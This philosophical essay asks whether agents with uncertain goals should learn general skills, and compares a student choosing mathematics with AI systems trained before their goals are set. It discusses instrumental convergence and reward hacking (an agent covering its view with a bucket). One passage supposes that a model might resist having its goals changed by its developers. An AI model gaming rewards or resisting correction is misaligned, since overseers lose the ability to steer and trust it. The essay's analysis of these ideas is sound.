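# Choosing What to Learn When Goals Are Uncertain

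## The argument in outline

An agent has goal uncertainty when it does not know which final goal it will act on later. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and it may be unknown, vague, changing or not yet formed. People with uncertain goals are often advised to learn something broadly useful because that keeps their options open. Mathematics is the usual example. This advice rests on several claims about the agent, about mathematics, and about what else the agent could do with the time. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

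### Two cases

A year-10 pupil (aged 14 or 15) who was strong in mathematics had "no idea" what she wanted to do after school and asked for advice on Newcastle University's *Postgraduate Students* page. Clarissa Barratt, a physics PhD student there, answered in 2020 that the pupil should try to keep studying mathematics if she enjoyed it, because it is useful in anything from finance to engineering to game design.

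In *When To Do What You Love*, the essayist Paul Graham (2024) gives similar advice to an older student who cannot decide between degrees in mathematics and economics. He recommends mathematics, because moving from mathematics to economics later is easier than moving the other way. He calls this "staying upwind". His claim is narrower than Barratt's argument that mathematics is useful in many jobs, since he says only that it makes a later switch possible. A student who switches at 22 might still know less economics than someone who started with it. Writers on careers make the same point about portable skills in general, and *The Three Axes of Success* (2026) calls such skills a "real option" to change direction, a term from finance.

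The other case is an AI system whose developers make it capable before anyone has decided what it will be used for. A company trains a language model on a wide range of material without knowing what objective it will be given. Later, a user types in an objective, the model works out a plan, and software carries it out. Tarsney (2025) describes this kind of set-up in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Research on learning machines has smaller and older examples. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes an early model in which a program made a new skill out of each striking event it met, such as a light coming on or a bell ringing, in case the skill was useful later.

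The student who learns the mathematics will also be the one who has the goal. With the language model, the company decides what the system learns, but the goal may come from a user the company has never met. The argument fits the AI case most directly if one treats the company as the uncertain agent.

### The notions the argument uses

An agent here is anything that picks actions for their results: a person, an organisation, or a program that behaves as if it did so. Its final goals are what it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants because they lead to something else. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the example of someone who donates to an organisation for the poor to make people better off. Making people better off is her final goal. Donating is instrumental, so she would stop if she found out that the money did no good.

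Learning mathematics to keep options open is an instrumental goal pursued before the final goal is known. Saving money and gathering information can be too, but a skill differs from both. Money is useful for almost any goal, but spending it on one leaves less for the next, whereas a skill is not used up when it is used. An agent can also receive money as a gift, but has to spend time learning a skill. Information changes which option an agent picks, while a skill changes how well the agent can carry an option out, or whether it can do so at all. For example, a student who discovers that she faints at the sight of blood has learned something important about a career in medicine without acquiring a skill, while one who learns to integrate has acquired a skill but may know no more than before about what she wants to do with her life.

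A general skill helps with many of the goals an agent might turn out to have, while a specific skill helps a great deal with one goal and little with the others. Comparing them under uncertainty requires expected value, which is found by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to become an engineer or a translator. If a technical drawing course is worth 10 to her as an engineer and nothing as a translator, its expected value is 5. If a mathematics course is worth 8 to her as an engineer and 4 as a translator, its expected value is 6. The mathematics course is therefore the better choice, even though the drawing course is worth more to an engineer.

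The student may still do badly by taking mathematics because of its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of her time. If she could have spent the same months in a job worth 7 to her, whichever career she ends up in, then by taking mathematics she gives up 7 to gain 6.

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that brought high rewards more frequent. The rule that assigns these numbers, the reward function, stands in for a goal, but a program can earn high rewards without achieving that goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts the case of an agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head. Someone has to supply a reward function before this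 kind of training can start, even if nobody has decided what the finished system is for. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to build ability first and choose the purpose later has therefore already partly specified a goal.

### The six premises

With these notions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent will act later on goals that it cannot state now.
2. Some skills help with most of the goals it might have.
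3. Mathematics is one of those skills.
4. The goal will become clear in time for the agent to use the skill.
5. Nothing else that the learning time could buy is worth more.
6. Becoming more able before the goals are settled does no harm.

If all six premises hold, the agent should spend the time on mathematics. An agent that cannot state its goal (1) would have to guess which specific skill to learn. Learning a general skill avoids that guess (2), and mathematics is a general skill (3). When the goal becomes clear, the agent can apply the skill to it (4). These four premises show only that learning mathematics is worth something. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that it is worth more than the alternatives. That comparison considers only opportunity cost, which is what else the agent could have done with the hours, so premise 6 is needed to rule out bad consequences of having the ability.

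The premises do different work, and the damage varies with the one that fails.

Without the uncertainty (1), choosing what to learn is ordinary planning. A student who is sure she wants to be a nurse should find out what nurses need to know. That will include some mathematics, because nurses work out doses.

If premise 2 fails and no skill helps with most goals, the agent has to gamble on the most likely goal, learn a little for each of several, or wait. It is less serious if only premise 3 fails, because the argument still works with another skill in place of mathematics, such as writing or programming. Graham supports the upwind strategy but thinks programmers need much less math than most university departments like to admit. He recalls that when he told a professor at Cornell he was interested in AI, the professor told him to major in math.

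Premise 4 can fail because the goal never becomes clear, or becomes clear only after the skill has faded or the chance to use it has gone. The agent then loses the skill's option value, which is the extra value a choice has because it lets the agent respond later to what it has learned by then. The agent may keep some robustness, meaning that it does tolerably well whichever goal is right, even if it never learns which. For example, someone who never settles on an aim still has to compare loans. But robustness is a smaller benefit than the advice promises, and it may favour a different skill.

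Graham himself gives reasons to doubt premise 5. He thinks that people who cannot choose between following their interests and making money usually don't know what makes them happy, what the various kinds of work are really like, or how well they could do them. His first recommendation is to become more certain by trying out work that interests them, starting at once. Staying upwind comes after that. The two recommendations compete for the same hours, and if a goal becomes clear only when a person tries things, a year spent on mathematics instead delays the clarity that premise 4 takes for granted.

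Premise 6 is close to trivial for a fifteen-year-old with a textbook, but much less so for an AI system. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in its own right. In surroundings full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The agent acquired this goal as it became more able, though nobody had chosen it. If this kind of thing happens at a larger scale, it may be right to put off learning a skill until the goals are settled, even if the skill is general, useful and easy to learn.

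### Where AI research stated the idea

The idea behind premise 2, that ability serves almost any goal, is well known from work on the risks of AI. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless their designers counteract this tendency. He set out the reasoning step by step in the accompanying talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal, whatever that goal is, by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. A more efficient algorithm or a faster rate of learning improves everything the system does from then on, so almost any goal gives it a reason to make such changes.

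His example, from his website Self-Aware Systems, is a robot that plays chess. He writes that if it had access to its own code, it would have a motive to study computer science and compiler design, since better algorithms lead to better chess. This looks much like the student's situation, in that the robot takes up a broad subject for what it makes possible, but the robot already has a definite goal for the subject to serve.

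Bostrom (2012) stated the idea in its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of his examples is cognitive enhancement, meaning improvement in rationality and intelligence, because an agent that makes better decisions is more likely to get what it wants. More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists self-improvement, along with self-preservation and power-seeking, among the subgoals that would help with almost any goal.

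Bostrom qualifies this part of the thesis, and his qualifications bear on premises 3 and 5. He writes that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's final goals and situation. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities, but an agent that never bets loses little by keeping such beliefs. An agent with reliable experts to ask may have little need to know things itself. Because learning takes time and effort, an agent may reasonably prefer to know less. His illustration is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. He does say that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals had hardly any upper limit and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. He leaves open whether there are other such cases.

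Others doubt that being useful makes something worth doing. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) imagines a system that makes paperclips and builds a more capable successor. If the successor gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the older system loses. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to stay as it is. Omohundro had recognized a version of this danger. A modification that subtly changed a system's goals would ruin its whole future, judged by its current goals. He concluded that the system would modify itself very carefully, while Salib concludes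 that it will probably prefer not to modify itself until it can make sure the improved version shares its goals.

All of these writers reason about agents that already have a goal. In their arguments, an observer who does not know what the agent wants tries to predict what it will do. Tarsney explicitly models the observer's ignorance by drawing the agent's goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and he assumes that the agent is certain its goals will not change. The student, by contrast, does not know her own goals and still has to choose what to learn.

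An observer predicting what an agent will probably do can check whether an action helps with most of the agent's possible goals. An agent that is unsure of its own goals and has to choose for itself must also consider how much the action helps or harms each one. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, and a year of mathematics improves the result by 1 for nine of them. The tenth is to become a ballet dancer, which needs an early start, so the lost year worsens the result by 20. The expected value of the year of mathematics is (9 − 20)/10, or −1.1, even though it helps with nine of the ten goals. The agent also needs a common scale for comparing a gain in one life with a loss in another, which the observer can do without.

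Omohundro comes closest to the student's position when he says that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, which gives the system reason to clarify them before it changes itself. Even then, the system already has a goal to discover. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He mentions people who decide to have a child although they do not particularly like children, expecting that they will come to love their own. Such people foresee a new final goal and choose to acquire it. The reasoning about chess robots starts from an agent's present goals and considers only what would serve them, so it does not settle whether a prospective parent should prepare for the goals she has now or the ones she is about to acquire.

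## Unknown, vague and changing goals

The argument's first premise is that the agent will later act on goals it cannot state now, which could happen for four reasons. The agent may already have a fixed goal but not know it, like a taste it has not discovered. The goal may be vague, so that even perfect self-knowledge would not give a precise answer. The agent may know exactly what it wants now but expect to want something else later. Or it may have no final goal yet, at least in the part of life it is deciding about. The advice to prepare is the same in each case, but it only makes sense if the agent has some reason now to care whether the later goal gets achieved.

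The example throughout is the student who might become an engineer or a translator. She has time for one course. The drawing and mathematics courses are worth the same as before, and she can now also choose a language course.

| Course | Worth for engineering | Worth for translating |
|---|---|---|
| Technical drawing | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 4 |
| Language | 0 | 10 |

### Unknown but fixed

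Suppose the student is suited to only one of the two careers but cannot yet tell which. Nothing she studies will change which one it is. She already has the goal, so she has a reason to prepare for it, much as someone with a ticket to an unknown destination has a reason to pack the right clothes. If the two careers are equally likely, mathematics is still the best choice, scoring 6 against 5 for both the language course and drawing.

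This result depends on the unstated assumption that a point of success in engineering is worth as much to her as a point in translating. If each translating point in the right-hand column counts double, the language course has an expected value of 10, mathematics 8 and drawing 5, with the same probabilities. If a translating point is worth only a quarter of an engineering point, drawing has an expected value of 5 and mathematics 4.5. Mathematics is the best choice only if a translating point is worth between a half and four thirds of an engineering point.

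Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares averaging without a common scale to working out the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. The difficulty comes from the way decision theorists usually put numbers on what someone values. They pick any two numbers for the worst and best outcomes. For every other outcome, they look for a gamble between those two that the person finds equally good. If she finds an outcome as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its number is 70% of the way from the lowest to the highest. Because the two end numbers are arbitrary, each goal gets its own scale, and there is no way to convert between them.

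Pettigrew rejects one possible fix for this, which is to give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1 under every goal. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible scenarios. Each new worst outcome is given the 0 and pushes everything else up, so a lemon ice cream gains value for Michael just because he has imagined something worse. Similarly, if the student imagined a year abroad that would be twice as good for a translator as the language course, the rule would halve the other numbers in the right-hand column. Mathematics would then drop to 5, level with drawing, even if nobody was offering her a year abroad.

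Jacob Ross has suggested another method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right: find two outcomes that all the theories value equally and use them as fixed points. Pettigrew doubts that a person whose values change can find such outcomes, because a change in what she cares about tends to change the value of every complete way her life could go. But she may still find that some differences in value stay the same. His example is someone for whom eating chocolate rather than vanilla ice cream adds as much to her life as it did before.

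The student could do something similar if she is sure that living near her sister would add the same value to her life in either career. She can ask how much of that value she would give up to be well trained for each. This gives her a common unit but not a common zero, which is enough here because moving the zero changes every course's expected value equally. If she added 6 to each number in the translating column, each course would gain 3 in expected value and the ranking would stay the same. But Pettigrew shows that the zero also matters when a choice affects which values the person ends up with.

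### Vague

Now suppose the student wants work that brings people closer together, but there is no hidden fact about whether this means building telephone networks or translating novels. She could think about it for a year without discovering an answer. Pettigrew describes how decision theorists represent this state of mind using many sets of numbers for her values instead of one. Each set is a precise version of what she wants, and she counts as preferring one option to another only if every version ranks it higher. If the versions disagree, she has no preference, but she isn't indifferent either. An indifferent student would change courses for a free calculator, whereas this student might still have no preference.

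A skill is therefore clearly favoured only if it is better on every version. Suppose one version counts only engineering and another counts only translating. Drawing beats mathematics on the first and the language course beats it on the second, so she has no clear reason to prefer mathematics to either. She does have a clear reason to prefer it to a year of idling, worth 3 on both versions. General skills will often have no clear advantage over specific ones, because a specific skill usually does more for its own goal.

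Mathematics does better if the goal is only slightly vague. Suppose every version of the goal counts both kinds of work and gives engineering between 45% and 65% of the weight. Mathematics is then the best course on every version, because it is best whenever engineering's share is between about 43% and 67%. She could also average over the versions, as she did when the goal was unknown. But the weights she gave the versions would not be probabilities, since no version is the correct one. Choosing those weights would mean deciding what she wants, which is a way of settling the goal.

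A sceptic on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI, questioned whether a system with a vague goal could improve itself at all. The sceptic argued that a system needs a specific goal to work out which actions are useful and to judge whether an attempted improvement has succeeded. Mathematics has clear rules but, unlike chess, no clear definition of winning, so it is much less clear what would count as success for a program meant to be better at mathematics than Terence Tao, a leading mathematician.

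The main reply was that people can win at chess without wanting checkmate for its own sake, so ability does not have to be tied to one built-in goal. The person who gave this reply also denied that a system's goals could be vague in the way the sceptic meant, arguing that its goals are just the outcomes it tends to produce. Those outcomes may be very complicated or vary over time, but they cannot be logically incoherent, because an incoherent outcome cannot happen. Another participant suggested the goal of painting everything red and also painting everything blue, and was told that this is not a goal because nothing could bring it about. The participant objected that if goals are just effects, then volcanoes have goals too, and argued that a goal is something inside the system that causes the effects and that an observer can be wrong about.

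A student cannot infer her goal from results she has not produced yet, so defining goals by outcomes is little help to her, though it may suit an observer who wants to predict what a machine will do. But the sceptic's requirement is also too strong for her. Even if she has no idea what she wants from life, she can check that she is getting better at integration by doing problems with known answers, though she cannot check whether integration was worth getting better at.

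### Changing

Suppose instead that the student definitely wants to be an engineer now, but expects to lose interest at about thirty and want to translate. If she judges by her present goal, only the engineering column counts, so she should choose drawing, at 10, over mathematics, at 8. The 4 points that mathematics would give her as a translator don't count, because she does not want to translate now. If the change comes before she has done any engineering, drawing won't serve her present goal either. She would then have more reason to prevent the change, perhaps by signing a long contract with an engineering firm, than to study.

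Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, who faces a choice of this kind. Fernando's pension scheme offers him an irreversible option to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He likes the idea now, but knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If only his present values count, he should sign up, and it is an advantage that he won't be able to undo the decision later.

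Omohundro expected AI systems to protect their goals for similar reasons. The LessWrong post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* objects that a program might happen to make intelligent decisions without any explicit goals in its design, and would then have no particular reason to keep its goals stable. One commenter replied that an agent steers the future towards its goals, and its own later design is a part of the future it can easily control, so it will tend to build successors that share those goals. Another commenter thought such arguments were true of systems defined in the right way, but saw no compelling reason to believe anyone would build one. Whether goal preservation is an obstacle may therefore depend a good deal on how the agent works.

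It also depends on the goal. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) considers Ulysses, who is about to sail past the Sirens. If Ulysses expected them to take away his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else. He ties himself to the mast because he expects them to take away his desire to survive, and he wants to survive however he feels later. The student may care about engineering the way Ulysses cares about broccoli. If so, she can accept the change, because she wants to enjoy her work and she will enjoy translating.

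Some philosophers and economists think all changes of preference are like this. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew illustrates their view with someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety, but has wanted physical pleasure all along. If they are right, the student's case is much like having an unknown but fixed goal, and there is again some reason to learn mathematics. Pettigrew doubts that the view covers every case. When someone who values time with friends becomes a parent and comes to value time with the child more, it is hard to say what single thing the person wanted all along.

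If the change is real, Pettigrew thinks the present self should not consider only its own values. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, with the current one deciding for all of them. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that he must give his future selves some weight because his decision affects them. He does this by taking a weighted average of what the various selves value. In his main example, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value being an officer at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Pettigrew leaves out her past selves for simplicity. If her present self has weight *w*, the police job scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and the conservation job scores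 5, so she should join the police if *w* is below five sevenths.

For the student, *w* is the weight given to the engineer she is now, and 1 − *w* is the weight given to the translator she expects to become. Drawing scores 10*w*, language scores 10(1 − *w*), and mathematics scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*). Mathematics wins if *w* is between three sevenths and two thirds. These limits are the same as for the vague goal, but here *w* represents how much her present self should count relative to her later one. If she gives the later translator less than a third of the weight, she should still choose drawing.

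Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend on how closely two selves are connected. They are connected if one made sacrifices that benefit the other, if they share memories and beliefs, or if they have values in common. The last factor creates a problem for the advice to learn something general. The more a person's goals will change, the less weight her later self may get, even though a big change is when a specific skill is most likely to become useless.

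Pettigrew's example of Blandine shows that preparation can remain useful after a complete change of goals. For years she wanted to make music. She practised her instruments, and she also worked hard at school because she did not expect to earn much from music and wanted other skills to live on. Then she lost interest in music and took up physics, and her earlier efforts got her a university place to study it. The example supports learning general skills, but Blandine had not been preparing for a change of goals. Her need for an income as a musician was reason enough to study. Pettigrew adds that her past selves would have been distraught to learn what became of their efforts. He argues that she may reasonably give their values some weight when she decides between physics and a friend's band.

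The weighted average has a technical problem, which Pettigrew shows with an example about adopting a girl called Sophie. He knows that his tastes will shift as he learns whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. If he describes the outcomes as adopting and not adopting, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he instead describes them by Sophie's character and gives his present and later selves equal weight, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1. The better choice has changed because he described the same situation in more detail. His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of his selves will ever care about. This may be manageable for someone like Aneri, who can foresee how police work will change her, but it is hard for a student who is unsure what she will care about.

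The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more basic difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she most cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) separate two problems for someone deciding whether to have such an experience. If her own experience is part of what she must evaluate, she lacks good evidence for predicting how valuable it will be. She also has to decide whether to count only the preferences she had beforehand. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of the book, Paul's answer is that choosing to become a parent, a soldier or a doctor is rational only if one values discovering what it is like, whether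 the experience turns out good or bad.

A mathematics course will rarely transform anyone, but the career or family life that follows may. If Paul is right, the student cannot be confident of the numbers in the translating column, because she does not know what it would be like to be someone who loves translating. The value of discovery would give her a reason to try translating, but not to study mathematics first. Some philosophers reply that she can treat an unknown value like any other uncertainty, by averaging over its possible values. Her problem would then be roughly the same as with an unknown but fixed goal, though she would be much less sure of the numbers.

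Sometimes a person's present goals support preparing for different ones. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. Similarly, if a student would like to become someone who loves translating, preparing her future self to translate is part of what she wants now. Pettigrew does not think that such wishes about what to value can settle the matter in general, because they often change along with everything else and it is not obvious why they should take priority.

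### Not yet formed

Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wanted to do something with her life but had no idea what, much like the year-10 pupil who asked Newcastle University for advice. Kate wanted to settle on a career, and eventually she chose to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other goals.

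Schmidtz argues that the reason for choosing a goal can differ from the reason for pursuing it afterwards, so Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career and come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, a scholar might cultivate a love of writing because it will help them get a university job, and still want to write after retiring. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason for the career when she stopped caring about prestige. But her wish to settle on a career went away because she achieved it, and surgery can still matter to her.

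Kate already has some goals to start from. A commenter on the LessWrong post about AI systems working out their goals suggested that a program designed to pursue a goal would do nothing if that goal were blank. Schmidtz largely agrees with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that people can ask what their final goals should be only if they already care about some things. Most people find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. Schmidtz argues that these unchosen goals can get a person started without supporting everything that follows, as a launching pad does for a rocket.

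An agent without a final goal can have reasons to prepare, but those reasons do not clearly favour learning a general skill. Wanting to be competent is a reason to get good at something, but drawing would satisfy that want as well as mathematics would. Wanting a career is a reason to keep several careers within reach, especially since, as Schmidtz notes, an activity only counts as a possible career if there is a market for it. But Kate, who is sure only that she wants a career, will not have one if she keeps adding options and never commits to any of them.

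The student's best choice depends on whether the course affects her goal. If her interests will form in the same way whatever she studies, the calculation is the same as for an unknown but fixed goal, and mathematics is best, with 6 against 5 for each of the others. But people can come to value what they practise. Suppose drawing would certainly make her want to be an engineer, the language course would certainly make her want to translate, and mathematics would leave the chances even. Drawing and language are then worth 10 each, because the skill will match the goal, while mathematics is still worth 6. It also starts to matter that both goals are scored from a common zero. Adding 6 to every number in the translating column raises the language course to 16 and mathematics to 9, but leaves drawing at 10. This breaks the tie between drawing and language, whereas the same change did not affect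 the ranking when her goal was fixed.

### Which situations support the argument

The argument is strongest when the student's goal is fixed but unknown, provided she can compare success in the two careers and neither matters far more to her than the other. It is almost as strong when her goal has not yet formed, as long as her studies will not shape it. If they will, a specific skill may be the better choice. When her goal is vague, she can be confident that mathematics is better than doing nothing, but she can prefer it to a specific skill only if the precise versions of her goal are fairly close together. The argument is weakest when her goal changes, because she has to want the change or give real weight to a later self who does not share her aims.

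A company that trains a language model for users it has not met can treat their goals as unknown but fixed, and it has a commercial reason to want those goals served. But if the model itself had a goal and expected its developers to replace it, the model would be like the student who expects to stop wanting to be an engineer. It might have no reason to learn anything for the sake of the new goal, and some reason to resist getting it. Premise 1 is therefore too weak, because it must also require the agent to care now whether its later goals are achieved.

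## What makes a skill general

The argument's second premise is that some skills help with most of the goals an agent might have. Testing it requires a measure of how much a skill helps. For any one goal, take the best result the agent could get with the skill and subtract the best result it could get without it. This difference is the skill's gain for that goal. The skill's generality is its average gain over all the goals the agent might have, with each goal counting in proportion to its probability:

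generality = the sum, over all goals, of (probability of the goal) × (best result with the skill − best result without it)

The gain from a skill is never negative, because an agent can leave a useless skill unused. The gain doesn't include the time it takes to learn the skill, which the agent has to weigh separately. The measure also assumes that the agent knows its goal by the time it acts. Otherwise, the agent might have the skill and still not get the best result the skill allows.

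### Average and spread

Suppose the student now thinks she is equally likely to become an engineer, a nurse, a shopkeeper or a translator. She can take a course in either statistics or Mandarin. The table gives the best result she could get in each career.

| Career | With neither course | With statistics | With Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Nurse | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Shopkeeper | 10 | 14 | 10 |
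| Translator | 10 | 13 | 26 |

Statistics has gains of 5, 4, 4 and 3, and Mandarin has gains of 0, 0, 0 and 16. Both average 4, so the two courses have the same generality, but only statistics is general in the ordinary sense of helping with many goals. The average therefore has to come with some measure of spread, such as the smallest gain, which is 3 for statistics and 0 for Mandarin. The student has no reason to prefer either course if she cares only about expected value, but she should take statistics if she wants robustness.

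A skill can be relevant to every goal and still add very little to what the agent could do anyway, so the column for neither course matters as much as the other two. Suppose free software does most of the statistics that people in these careers need and raises every result in that column from 10 to 13. If someone who has taken the statistics course gets nothing extra from the software, the gains from the course fall to 2, 1, 1 and 0, and its generality drops from 4 to 1. Someone who knows Mandarin benefits from the software too, so the generality of Mandarin stays at 4. Bostrom's remark that an agent with reliable experts may have little need to know things itself is another example.

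A skill's generality also depends on the probability of each career, so it can change even when the courses stay the same. If the student thinks there is a 10% chance that she will translate and a 30% chance of each other career, statistics has a generality of 4.2 and Mandarin 1.6. If she instead gives translating a 40% chance and the others 20% each, statistics falls to 3.8 and Mandarin rises to 6.4.

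### Averaging over every possible goal

If we count every conceivable goal equally instead of guessing which are likely, we have no basis for preferring one search method over another. A search method here is a rule for deciding which possibility to try next, given the results of earlier tries. In their 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods that never try the same possibility twice do equally well after the same number of tries, averaged over all possible objectives.

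To see why, suppose each of three boxes is either empty or contains a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Ann opens boxes 1 and 2 and finds at least one coin in six of the eight. Ben opens box 1 and, if it is empty, opens box 3. He finds a coin in box 1 in four arrangements and in box 3 in two of the other four, so he also succeeds in six. No other rule for choosing two boxes does better, because when all eight arrangements count equally, the contents of an open box give no information about the closed ones.

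The choice of method starts to matter when some arrangements are impossible. If boxes 2 and 3 always have the same contents, only four arrangements remain. Opening boxes 1 and 2 reveals a coin in three of them, while opening boxes 2 and 3 reveals one in only two. Someone who knows that boxes 2 and 3 match can search better, but her advantage comes only from that knowledge of the boxes.

Ann has only two tries, so she cannot use Ben's method as well as her own, whereas someone who learns statistics can still do everything she could do before. The theorem therefore does not show that all skills are useless or equally useful. But there is a similar symmetry between skills. Suppose an agent's goal gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1, picked at random and separately for each outcome. If only one outcome is within reach, the agent can expect a value of 1/2. If a skill adds a second outcome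 and the agent can pick the better of the two, it can expect 2/3, so the skill's generality is 1/6. Algebra and juggling are equally general if each adds one outcome to the same starting set. The gain shrinks as more outcomes come within reach. An agent with nine gains only 1/110 from a tenth.

Algebra is more general than juggling if it makes more outcomes achievable, or if the outcomes it makes achievable are ones the agent is more likely to want. Both claims are plausible for a student, because she will probably want something that people usually want, and there are far more jobs for people who can calculate than for people who can juggle. A company that trains a language model can check such claims against what its users ask for. They are much harder to defend for an agent whose goals could be anything.

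### Random desires

Philosophers have studied what a powerful AI system would do if nobody had designed its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random. A number represents how much Sia likes each complete way the world could go. Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected number, that each number is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below that average, and that knowing how much Sia likes one world gives no information about the rest.

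He first considers a single decision between two acts. Whatever the acts are, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, so random desires do not favour improving her own mind over leaving it alone. Some desires count against improvement. For example, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself cleverer first would delay her.

When there are three or more acts and the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. The expected value of an act with a very uncertain result is an average over many worlds. Such averages tend to fall near the middle, so the act is seldom the best or the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He thinks that cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because Sia cannot know what she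 will choose once she is cleverer, so this effect would count slightly against learning.

The result most favourable to the student comes from a series of decisions that Gallow calls Take or Wait. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are ten prizes and she will end up with one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so if she looks ahead to what she will want to take later, she waits on the first day nine times out of ten. If she instead commits to a complete plan at the start, she chooses among ten plans, nine of which begin with waiting. In both cases, because her desires are random, Sia is more likely to make the choice that leaves her more choices later.

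Gallow found no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or gathering resources. A skill benefits from the effect only if learning it leads to more later choices than not learning it. The effect also does not depend on safety. In another of his examples, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices than the safe option, her random desires will tend to favour playing. A student who counted only the careers a course could lead to, and ignored the chance of failing it, would make a similar mistake.

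A reader of Gallow's work objected that most random desires would make control over the future valuable, so most agents with such desires would gather power early in a long game and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what randomly drawn desires would favour in that case. He accepts that power is useful if it means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without any downside, but he finds this trivial, since the ability to dance the Macarena with no downside is useful in the same sense. If power means having more options, he is less sure that it always helps, because more options take longer to think about and other people may resent the person who has them.

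Gallow's results cover how often Sia prefers one act to another, but not how much she gains from the act she prefers. They also apply to a mind nobody knows anything about. Gallow grants that training an AI system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. A teacher advising a 15-year-old has no reason to ignore what she knows about students that age.

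### Exploring before the reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact account of what an agent can do before it knows its goal. The paper considers a program in an environment with S states, such as the squares of a maze. In each episode the program takes H steps, choosing one of A actions at each. It first explores for many episodes without receiving any reward. Then someone gives it a reward function, and it has to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, using only the data it has already collected. The policy's expected total reward must be within a small amount ε of the best possible.

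Their algorithm generates practice goals. For each state and each step, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then uses an existing learning method to find policies that reach the state. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens. From these records it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state. Once the real reward function is given, it uses the estimates to calculate a policy.

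The program can ignore states that it has almost no chance of reaching, because they hardly affect the total reward under any policy. In one example, the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds once in a million attempts. If the program ignores every state it has less than a one in 100,000 chance of reaching, it doesn't need to learn what happens in that state.

Jin and colleagues prove that the program needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms. They also prove that, in general, any method needs at least about S²AH²/ε². A program that knows its reward function from the start needs only about SAH²/ε². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the practice needed by at least about S, or roughly fifty in a maze of 50 squares. This is roughly because a program that knows the reward only has to learn how good each action is, while one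 that doesn't has to learn how often the action leads to each of the S states.

In return, the same data works for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent designs them after seeing the data. A program that waited for each reward function and practised for it from scratch would need about SAH²/ε² episodes every time. If exploring in advance takes only as many episodes as the lower bound, it needs fewer episodes in total once there are more than about S reward functions. A company with many users might have that many to serve. A student who will have one career does not, and if she will still have time to practise after she finds out what she wants, by these formulas she would do better to wait.

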